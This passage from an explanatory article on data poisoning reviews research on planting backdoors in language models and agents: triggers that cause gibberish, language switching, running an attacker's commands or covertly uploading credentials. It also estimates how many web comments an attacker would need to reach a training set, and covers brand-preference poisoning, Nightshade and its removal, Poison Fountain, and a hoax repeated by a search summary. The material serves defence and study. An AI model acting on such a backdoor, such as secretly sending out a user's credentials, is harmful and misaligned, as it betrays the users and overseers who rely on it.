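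They also took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and just before the end. All three learned the German backdoor after four batches made up entirely of poisoned samples. Each batch held 1,024 samples, so this took about 4,000. Packing poisoned samples together takes more of them than spreading them out, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behaviour. An outsider's documents would normally be spread out. Even so, the figure of 250 clearly doesn't hold for every behaviour and every way of training.

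The pattern also held in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 questions and answers. In each case, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the German backdoor to work more than 80% of the time. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. On Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, they planted a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, and a hundredfold increase in clean examples again made little difference.

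The word "near-constant" in the title allows for a slight dependence on dataset size. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers fitted the attack success rate S to the poison count m and the dataset size n:

S = (2/n)^(0.9^m).

Solving for m gives

m = log[log(n/2) / log(1/S)] / log(1/0.9).

The dataset size is inside two logarithms, so it has very little effect on m. For an 80% success rate, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises m by only about 17%. Only this ratio is useful here, because the formula with its printed coefficients gives lower counts than those observed in the experiments. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

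The training settings mattered much more than the dataset size. A 16-fold increase in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. A gray-box attacker doesn't know the learning rate, so they can't work out the required number in advance.

Clean text may dilute the poison so little for the same reason as with stamped images, which is that no clean example contains the trigger. Poison without a trigger has no such protection, because clean text gives the model competing evidence about the same inputs. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this case by corrupting a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measuring the relative rise Δ in perplexity on clean text. They found

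Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and the length of training. For a given model, a fixed number of bad documents therefore does less general damage as the dataset grows. The near-constant count applies to backdoors and can't be assumed for indiscriminate poisoning.

The other half of the explanation is that larger models need fewer poisoned examples, and the evidence for this is mixed. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned fine-tuning examples than one with 1.5 billion from the same family. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found no clear trend with size among three models with 1 to 4 billion weights, though that range is narrow.

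### Whether the backdoor survives later training

The 72 models had only been pretrained, but a developer who wants a chatbot trains the model further. This post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then training on people's preferences between answers. An attacker who can poison only the pretraining data has no control over post-training.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, but at very different speeds. In Pythia, the German backdoor faded slowly over more than 1,700 further steps of pretraining. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set it off too. Clean training quickly corrected this, leaving the backdoor weaker but harder to discover by accident. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000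 clean examples.

Training aimed at removing the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia.

The main evidence that pretraining poison can survive comes from Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They tried four attacks:

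| Intended behaviour | Trigger | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeat the prompt, which may hold private text | Yes | Leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models, except in the smallest model |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Prefer a chosen product or believe a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

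The attacker in this study didn't know the model's architecture or the format its developer would use for conversations, so the attack fits the gray-box definition. The gibberish backdoor also persisted at a poison rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens, more than twice the number in the 250 documents.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the harmful-request backdoor properly, since the trigger often made them write incoherent text. Another explanation fits both studies, though neither group tested it. Safety training contains many harmful requests with refusals, so it directly counteracts that backdoor, just as English answers to German questions counteract the German one. Ordinary post-training has no examples of a model writing gibberish or repeating a prompt, so it does little to counteract backdoors that cause those behaviors. This explanation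 is incomplete, because an earlier study that both groups cite found that backdoors planted by fine-tuning can survive safety training.

Poison without a trigger may fade more in larger models. Graf and colleagues used posted comments to make very small models favour one name over another. Instruction fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

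Removing a backdoor introduced through fine-tuning is similarly unpredictable. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that renewed safety training cut one backdoor's success rate from 56% to 6% in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the rate stayed high in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Harder behaviours need more poison

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a model can learn. Souly and colleagues left open whether a more complex behaviour would require more poisoned documents, and mentioned agents, which are models that can run commands and use other software. Three studies from 2026 have since planted backdoors in agents.

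In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into command-line agents. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could add documents to the pretraining text but knew nothing about the architecture or later training, which makes this the closest of the three to a gray-box attack.

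In the other two studies, the attacker fine-tunes and publishes a model, and so controls the whole training process. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026, without mentioning it in their replies. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents to run a harmful command when a trigger appeared in a file or other material they read, and tested them on software projects unlike those in the training data.

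| Study | Behaviour | Training with poison | Poison count | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Write gibberish | Pretraining | 250 | Every model |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German | Fine-tuning | 50–90 | Over 80% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Upload credentials | Fine-tuning | Under 750 | Never reached 90% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Upload credentials | Fine-tuning | From about 1,000 | Often 90% or more |
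| Syros and colleagues | Run a harmful command | Fine-tuning | About 240 | 0% |
| Syros and colleagues | Run a harmful command | Fine-tuning | About 1,200 | 84–95% |
| Hu and colleagues | Run a harmful command | Pretraining | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | Run a harmful command | Pretraining | About 500,000 | 20% |

The counts for Syros and colleagues come from their poison rates, which are 10% and 50% of about 2,400 clean tasks. The percentages for Hu and colleagues are the share of prompts on which the agent, after all post-training, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. They come from single runs of the largest model with a rare string of characters as the trigger.

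The experiments in the first and seventh rows used similar amounts of text, but the gibberish experiment produced a reliable backdoor with 420,000 tokens, while the 2,500 short documents, which held about 500,000, produced a barely detectable one. Post-training may explain some of the difference, since the gibberish models had none. But it can't explain why the coding agents of Syros and colleagues failed with 240 examples, and their attacker had the advantage of choosing the training method.

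The form of the poisoned documents and the size of the model changed the results as much as the amount of poison did. Hu and colleagues tested a trigger that was any file path containing a certain company's name, at a poison rate of 0.1%. Their 4-billion-weight model ran the command on 92.7% of prompts, averaged over several runs, when the poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, but on only 3.2% when the documents were sample conversations that demonstrated it. The success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for poison without a trigger.

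The number of poisoned examples still mattered more than their share. Pallakonda and colleagues carried out 161 fine-tuning runs on one model, varying the poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even with the least clean data, where 750 examples would make up 49% of the training set. This is a weaker test than the GPT-3.5 experiments because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold there. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

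When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also uploaded credentials without the trigger, which would soon expose the attack. Syros and colleagues kept their clean data fixed, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data.

Their backdoors did survive up to 22 steps of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks, with success rates almost unchanged at 96% for the smaller model and 84% for the larger. Here too, the later training did not directly target the backdoor.

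*Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), also describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of its named authors also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so the two publications don't independently confirm each other.

### From the experiments to a commercial model

The largest model in the 250-document experiment had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, while developers of leading models train on trillions. If 250 documents were still enough for a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the poison would make up about one token in 24 million. Nothing in the results suggests a point at which the pattern breaks, but the experiment covered only a twentyfold range of model sizes, and this would extend the trend a long way.

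*Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French models, shows that pretraining backdoors also work at 24 billion weights. Its developers planted triggers that switch the language, and these worked more than 98% of the time in the 8- and 24-billion-weight models and more than 89% of the time in the 1.5-billion-weight model. But they used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, about a hundred times as many as in the 250-document test, so the result doesn't show whether a few hundred would be enough. None of the 2026 studies described here repeated the 250-document test on a larger model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

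The experiments also assumed that every poisoned document reached the training set, but a quality filter could easily catch a page of random tokens. If each attempt had the 6.5% chance estimated for a well-timed Wikipedia edit, getting 250 documents into the data would take about 3,850 edits, and editors would probably remove such obvious vandalism faster than average.

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a poison rate of 0.1% is practical, because Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, and an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. But on those figures, the attacker would have to make well-timed edits that replace the whole text of more than a third of all English articles.

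## Comments posted on other people's web pages

Zhang and colleagues' argument about Wikipedia depends on how much of the training text comes from it, and that share can be tiny in newer datasets. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later model in the OLMo series, reports that Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04% of the model's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens. An attacker who altered 6.5% of that text would control about 0.0026% of the tokens, far less than 0.1%. The developers used a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, so later edits could not have reached the model through it.

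Most of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web and publishes copies of the pages it visits. Many of these pages have a comment section where strangers can add text. Graf and colleagues measured how often such a comment would end up in a training set.

### The inclusion probability of a comment

Graf and colleagues examined part of a Common Crawl collection from late 2025. They found 372,883 pages with a comment system, 85% of which used WordPress, a program that runs many blogs and small news sites. On 84,429 of the pages, a visitor could post without creating an account.

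They then estimated the inclusion probability as a product of three factors. An outsider could comment on 3.4% of all crawled pages. When a program converted the pages to plain text and discarded menus, buttons and other clutter, 71.9% of comments came through. The filters then kept 5.5% of the pages that contained those comments. The product is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%. An attacker who tried to comment on crawled pages at random would therefore get one comment into the training data for every 740 or so pages.

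The low figure for filtering probably has little to do with comments, since pages with comments were kept at about the same rate as other pages. The filters come from the pipeline behind Olmo 3, which started with 252.6 billion web documents. It removed pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols, repetition or common spam phrases, and pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, or 3.8% of the original.

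The filters mostly apply to whole documents, so a comment tends to be kept or removed along with the article above it. When the pipeline finds near-identical copies of a page, it keeps the most recently crawled one. This would favour a version with a new comment over an older version without it.

Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents from which Olmo 3's developers drew their training text, or 0.067%. The inclusion probability of 0.13% isn't directly comparable, because it is a share of the crawled pages, and the pipeline discards more than 96% of those. If the rates in the sample held for all 252.6 billion documents, about 340 million pages open to comments would survive and make up about 3.5% of the finished web collection, about fifty times Wikipedia's share. This is only a rough estimate of how much text is exposed, and no single attacker could comment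 on all of it.

### How many comments an attack would take

The 250 documents that produced a gibberish backdoor in every model tested by Souly and colleagues give a convenient target. With an inclusion probability of 0.13%, getting 250 poisoned pages into the data takes about

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts.

That number may greatly understate the work in one way, but it overstates it in another, because it counts every page the attacker looks at, including the 96.6% that don't accept comments. The attacker can see whether a page has a comment form and would skip those without one. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so the attacker would have to post only about 6,300 comments to get 250 into the data.

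The understatement comes from the length of the documents. Those of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. If an attack needs a certain amount of poisoned text, and not just a certain number of poisoned pages, it takes about 34 times as many comments:

| What the attack needs | Comments in the final data | Comments posted | Random pages tried |
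|---|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned pages | 250 | 6,300 | 190,000 |
| 420,000 poisoned tokens | 8,400 | 210,000 | 6.2 million |

Nobody has tested which row is more accurate. If the number of separate weight updates matters most, the first row is more accurate, but a 50-token comment may have less effect per update than a page of gibberish. A count for a triggered backdoor also doesn't show how many comments it would take to change how favorably a model describes a company, the kind of attack Graf and colleagues later tested.

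### Why advertisements did not get through

Buying ad space looks like an easier way to place text on other people's pages. Ad networks automatically fill spaces on thousands of sites, and the site owners don't approve each ad. Graf and colleagues therefore looked for advertisers' text in the same part of Common Crawl.

The researchers found over a million advertising spaces on 330,567 pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, 0.15% held an image banner, and none held a text advertisement. The researchers could not classify the rest. Most spaces were empty because the network chooses the advertisement when a visitor's browser runs the code on the page, often by holding an instant auction among advertisers. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it and never runs the code, so the network doesn't fill the space.

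Some other crawlers do run the code. To imitate them, Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 of the pages with an automated browser and waited for the advertisements to load. Of 40,746 advertising spaces, 76% now held an advertisement inside a frame, which is a separate web page displayed within the first one. Browsers keep the contents of such frames apart from the surrounding page for security reasons, so the advertiser's words still did not appear in the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser; it consisted of topic suggestions generated by Google and stray pieces of code.

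An attacker who pays an advertising network can get content onto web pages, but the probability that it enters the training set is practically zero. This result does not cover sponsored articles, affiliate links or banners that a site sells directly. Graf and colleagues left these out because the site owner decides what appears, which makes them hard to place in large numbers.

### What rewriting removes and keeps

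Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this step. They took the four kinds of attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, planted each in more than 250 pages that had already passed the filters, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Kind of poison | What had to survive | Pages on which it survived |
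|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the garbled text | 1.2% |
| A prompt repeated after a trigger | The word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one name is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing a paragraph keeps its meaning but removes meaningless trigger words and runs of random characters, because they look like errors. Most of the harmful answers remained, but without the trigger, a model can't learn from them to respond to it. About two thirds of the false or slanted claims also remained, because they are part of the paragraph's meaning.

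Rewriting would therefore stop nearly all of the gibberish poison on which the figure of 250 is based, but it would protect much less against propaganda, so Graf and colleagues chose slanted claims for their training experiment.

### Teaching a model to prefer a brand

The experiment used three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, the researchers wrote 20 short exchanges in which someone asks which is better and the answer always favours the same one. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text containing these exchanges, then measured how often each model preferred the favoured name. The exchanges had no trigger, because the attacker wants to influence everyone who asks.

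The table shows the change in that preference, in percentage points, compared with a model of the same size trained on clean text. "Base" models have only been pretrained, and "tuned" models have also been instruction-tuned on example conversations.

| Model size | Base, 0.001% of tokens poisoned | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
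| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the largest model chose the favoured name 71.5% of the time at the 0.1% poisoning rate, compared with 52.5% for an equivalent model trained on clean data. Larger models also learned the preference from less poison. Cutting the amount of poison by 99% reduced the effect by 84% in the smallest model but by only 41% in the largest.

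Instruction tuning removed most of this shift. In the largest model, only 2.6 of the 19 points remained, and the remaining shift no longer depended on the amount of poison. It was 2.3 points at the lowest rate, 3.3 at the middle rate (0.01%) and 2.6 at the highest. If the comments were still influencing the model, a hundredfold increase in poison should have made some difference, so part of the remaining shift may be chance.

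The form of the comments also mattered. The figures above come from exchanges labeled "User" and "Assistant", which look like chatbot transcripts and would be easy for a developer to filter out. Without the labels, the text read like an ordinary comment, and the largest base model's preference still shifted by 18.2 points. After tuning, however, that model's preference was 0.3 points below the clean model's, so this version of the attack had no measurable effect on the finished model.

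Zhang and colleagues had found that the same kind of poison, at the same rate of 0.1%, did survive post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights. The two studies used different models and training data, and neither explains why their results differ. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoors also survived post-training. So a developer can't count on post-training to remove whatever gets through, even though it nearly did so here.

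The lowest poisoning rate in the experiment, 0.001% of tokens, would be about 59 million tokens for Olmo 3, or 1.2 million comments of 50 tokens each. If each comment had a 4% chance of inclusion, the attacker would have to post about 30 million. This estimate assumes that the share of poisoned text determines the effect. A much smaller number might be enough for a little-known company, because the training set would contain less honest text about it. The experiment didn't test this, since all six names in it belong to well-known companies.

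Graf and colleagues have a similar worry about languages with little text online, where the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the text. Their inclusion estimate doesn't cover these languages, because the Olmo 3 pipeline keeps only English.

### What the simulation leaves out

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites because that could have harmed the sites and their users. They tested posting on private copies of WordPress set to allow anonymous comments, where their comments went through without a login. The 3.4% figure comes from searching the saved code of real pages for comment forms. Real sites may also have protections against automated posting that appear only after someone submits a comment, which the saved code doesn't show.

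Moderation is one such obstacle. According to WordPress' *Comment moderation*, the program runs several tests on each new comment and holds any that fail until the site's administrator approves or deletes them. An administrator can also choose to review every comment before it appears. A comment that is never approved has an inclusion probability of zero. The estimate also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so it assumes that the crawler will return after the attacker has posted. For both reasons, 0.13% is probably too high for a real attacker.

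The other two factors come from a single pipeline, and other pipelines could give quite different results. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same web pages through three text extractors and then the same filters. Only 39% of the pages that survived filtering did so with more than one extractor. Large public datasets also use different extractors. FineWeb uses Trafilatura, Nemotron-CC uses jusText, and DCLM and Olmo 3 use Resiliparse. Li, Gardner and colleagues recommend combining the output of several extractors, which gave them up to 71% more text but would also give a planted comment several chances to get into the dataset.

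The leading AI companies may run their own crawlers, with filters that nobody outside has seen, so 0.13% is best read as an estimate for one open pipeline rather than for the web in general.

Propagandists already have text in Common Crawl from their own websites, where they need nobody's permission to post. *Pravda in the pipeline* (DFRLab, 2026) reports an audit that found content there from the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites. DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, considers the network almost certainly intended to shape the answers of language models. A developer who knows the sites' addresses can block them all, but can't do the same with comments scattered over thousands of otherwise useful pages.

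### Closing the comment route

Developers could address poisoned comments when they convert pages to text. Graf and colleagues suggest dropping comments or filtering them more strictly than the article. Some extraction tools already let developers choose how to handle comments. Trafilatura's *Core functions* page lists an option, on by default, that includes comments along with the main text, and Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* page lists one for treating comment sections as main content. Dropping all comments would remove users' posts from discussion forums, where those posts are the main content. It also works only if the program correctly identifies the comment section.

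Another proposal is to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could also compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat text that visitors added in between as riskier. Most new comments are harmless, so this check could only flag pages for closer examination.

Website owners can lower the first factor in the product, the share of pages that accept a stranger's comment, by requiring an account, limiting how fast one visitor can post, or using moderation tools that detect repetitive comments. Because the factors multiply, halving this share halves the inclusion probability, regardless of the developer's filters. This would affect an attacker who posts only on pages with open forms less, since millions would remain open, but limits on posting speed would still slow down anyone who needed thousands of comments. WordPress runs on so many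 of these pages that stricter default settings could protect a large part of the web, including sites whose owners don't know about data poisoning.

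## Artists and website owners who poison on purpose

Some people poison their own pictures or web pages, usually because AI companies train on them without permission. They have no trouble getting the poison into training sets, since they decide what to publish and crawlers collect it. Many artists want companies to pay for their work or leave it alone. Some website owners resent the load that crawlers put on their servers. In a 2026 blog post, *Webmaster! It's time to serve slop to AI crawlers*, one owner complains of floods of pointless requests from AI companies' bots, most of which ignore robots.txt, the file that lists pages crawlers should leave alone. Others want to damage AI systems in general, regardless of whose data they were trained on.

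### Teaching a model that dogs look like cats

A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures to draw new ones from a written prompt. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to alter pictures so that a model trained on them draws the wrong thing for a particular word. The method has been available to artists as a free program since January 2024.

Suppose the word is "dog" and the wrong thing is a cat. The program starts from the artist's picture x of a dog and a picture a of a cat, which an image generator can supply. It then searches for the altered picture p that minimises

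‖φ(p) − φ(a)‖,

while keeping the visible difference between p and x below a fixed limit. As before, φ gives the features of a picture. Many text-to-image models, including Stable Diffusion, first convert each training picture into features and then learn to produce those features from the caption. A person sees a dog in p, and the caption correctly mentions a dog, but the model learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat. This is feature collision applied to a word instead of a single target image. The artist doesn't have the company's model, so the program computes the features on a surrogate.

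A small number of poison images can be enough because a model is trained on few pictures of most things. Shan and colleagues examined about 600 million captioned pictures from LAION-5B. More than 92% of the nouns in the captions each appeared with less than 0.04% of the pictures, or about 240,000. An artist who wants to change what the model associates with one word has to compete only with the pictures captioned with that word.

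Shan and colleagues tested the attack on four models. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures and further trained three finished ones (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) on 100,000. Fewer than 100 poison images could corrupt the pictures Stable Diffusion XL made for a chosen word. Poison made using one model still worked on a different model between 72% and 90% of the time, so an artist doesn't need to know which model a company will train. The damage also spread to related words, and poisoning many words at once made the model's pictures worse overall.

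The meaning of these results depends on the size of the training sets. A noun that appears with 0.04% of pictures would have only about 40 clean examples among 100,000, so 100 poison images would outnumber them. A company that trained on all 600 million would have up to 240,000 clean examples of the same noun. Shan and colleagues found that words with more clean pictures took more poison to corrupt. Clean pictures counteract this poison, as they do any poison without a trigger.

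They also poisoned only their own copies of the models. According to the LightShed project page, people have downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related program that protects an artist's style, more than 8.8 million times. The download count doesn't show how many poisoned pictures are online, how many ended up in a company's training set, or whether they made any commercial model worse.

### Detecting the poison and subtracting it

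Shan and colleagues tested several filters, such as one that discards pictures that match their captions poorly, against their own attack, Nightshade, and found that they had limited effect. None of these filters had been trained to recognize the changes Nightshade makes, as the network in *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) was. Because the protection programs are free to download, anyone can run them on ordinary pictures to make as many pairs of clean and altered versions as they need for training.

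*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the method. The network learns to ignore what a picture shows and to output only an estimate δ of the changes that a protection program made to it. The next step is to compute the entropy of δ, a measure of how much varied detail it contains. If the entropy is above a threshold, the picture counts as protected, and the trainer subtracts the estimate:

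cleaned picture = p − δ.

This works because the protection programs leave patterns that are more regular than the pictures they alter.

In tests, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged no clean ones. At that rate, a company would have to collect about 500,000 Nightshade pictures of dogs before LightShed missed 100 of them. For most nouns, the LAION collection contains fewer than half that many ordinary pictures. The detection rate applies to the version of Nightshade that Foerster and colleagues tested. A program that left different patterns might evade detection more often until somebody trained a new detector on it.

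If a company detected the poisoned pictures and discarded them, an artist who only wanted to stay out of the training set would still have succeeded. Removing the poison is a greater threat, because the company can then train on the pictures.

Simpler methods also work against such programs. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied tools meant to stop a model from copying an artist's style, a different task from Nightshade's. Ordinary techniques such as enlarging the picture with an AI upscaler greatly weakened the protection, and a user study confirmed that models could still imitate the artists' styles. Hönig and colleagues warn that the tools give artists a "false sense of security". *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) used general-purpose image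 generators to remove the changes made by six protection schemes. Unlike LightShed, this method required no training on examples of each scheme.

Before LightShed appeared, Nightshade's designers had told critics that they wanted to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures, not to break models, according to DailyAI. In The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023), Shan similarly presents the tool as an incentive for companies to work with artists. On this view, Nightshade can succeed even if its images can be filtered out, as long as filtering costs more than a licence. LightShed weakens that argument too, since a company can train a detector once and run it on every picture it collects.

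In a University of Cambridge announcement, Foerster calls for telling artists that they are still at risk and working with them to develop better protection.

### A fixed picture against later defences

The artist has to act first, and the altered pixels in a picture posted in January 2024 stay the same while the methods for removing them improve. LightShed appeared nineteen months after Nightshade's release, and the method based on general-purpose generators appeared six months after that. A company that trains a model in late 2026 on pictures it scraped in 2024 can use either method. The artist can post a better-protected version but can't take back the copies crawlers have already made.

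An artist's protection therefore fails if anyone invents a method that defeats it before the training run. Shan also confirmed to The Markup that Nightshade does not protect pictures that companies scraped before the artist used it. Companies have already scraped many artists' older work, and could train on those copies even if every new picture were perfectly protected.

Shan and colleagues argue that once a model has trained on poisoned pictures, the developer may have little choice but to return to an earlier version. That risk gives a company a reason to filter its pictures before training, even if it would not consider paying for them.

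### Faulty code for crawlers

Poison Fountain, announced in January 2026, offers website owners material to serve to AI crawlers in place of their own pages. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes the material as a nearly endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. On the project's website, its members call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A person involved told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies, but that person is the only source for the claim. The same person called the project a weapon, arguing that nobody can stop the technology from spreading.

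Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 samples of the service's output in August 2026 for *Anti-AI in the Wild*, which makes the organisers' claims about damage easier to examine. Three of the researchers checked 322 samples by hand and found a serious fault in 68%, such as a made-up fact, a misused programming function or broken logic. The code almost always had valid syntax, and in one example the only obvious fault was that two branches of a decision were swapped.

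They then ran the samples through published filtering pipelines:

| Material | FineWeb pipeline | C4 pipeline | DCLM pipeline | StarCoder2 pipeline (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% kept | 50.8% | 0.1% | – |
| Ordinary pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% | – |
| Poison Fountain code | – | – | – | 93.6% |
| Ordinary code from GitHub | – | – | – | 95.0% |

Filtering reduced the share of faulty code only from 66.5% to 65.2%, because these rules check a document's form, not its correctness. The text did better than ordinary pages partly because most ordinary pages were not in English. The figure for code also depends on somebody uploading the code to GitHub, since StarCoder2's developers took their code from public repositories, not web pages.

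Very little of Poison Fountain's output has reached Common Crawl, the public archive that many AI developers use. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl saved 14 Poison Fountain documents, all from the address run by the service's own developer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found one address where somebody else was running the service, but Common Crawl had no record of that address. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more, but the companies don't publish what they store.

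Poison Fountain's assorted mistakes have no trigger either, so the damage probably depends on their share of the data rather than on a fixed number of documents, such as the 250 used for the gibberish backdoor. To make up even 0.001% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, the organisers would need about 35,000 documents of the length used in the backdoor experiment. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues trained no model on Poison Fountain's output, so its effect is unknown.

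Few people seem to do the work. The developer wrote more than half of the posts in the project's own Reddit group, r/PoisonFountain, and released 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. Claims that the poison works appeared in 39.5% of the group's threads and doubts in 16.3%. Across 25 Reddit groups, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 3,312 posts about actions against AI, of which 4.6% concerned data poisoning. (They counted most posts about Nightshade separately, as image protection.)

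### The false report of Donald Trump's death

A larger Reddit group writes false stories for AI systems to pick up. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the group began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. The article calls it both r/poison and r/poisonai, and it appears to be separate from r/PoisonFountain. One of its posts falsely claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, after a bite from Vice President JD Vance. For a time, the AI summary at the top of DuckDuckGo's search results gave the same cause and date of death to users who asked.

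According to AdNews, DuckDuckGo's language model "absorbed" the story, which suggests training, but a search summary can repeat a falsehood that its model never trained on. In retrieval, the system searches for pages when a user asks a question and adds text from them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from that text, without any change to its weights.

The timing strongly suggests retrieval. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) appeared on 26 June, only 19 days after the supposed death. If training were the cause, a developer would have had to collect the post, train a model on it and put that model into the search engine within that time. One joke would also have had to outweigh a vast amount of training text about a living president, whereas a search for news of Trump's death could easily return a post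 on exactly that subject. The summary was correct again by August, which also fits retrieval, although a developer can block a particular answer by hand. AdNews quotes Reddit but not DuckDuckGo, so the cause is an inference. Asking the same model the same question with search turned off would have tested it directly.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a case with the same ambiguity, despite its title. A technology journalist posted an article that ranked him first among his colleagues at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. No developer collects a page, trains a model on it and releases it within a day, so the chatbots must have found the article on the web.

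The pranksters need only one page that ranks highly for one question to mislead a search summary, and the error can disappear as soon as the page does. Changing a trained model requires enough text to survive filtering and outweigh what other people have written, but the result may last until the developer replaces or retrains the model. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that poisoning attacks are "pretty effective", but the article's only example is the search summary, which is not evidence that the group has altered any model's weights. The post could still enter a later training set, but so could the news stories that call it a hoax.

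### Consent, bargaining power and harm to users

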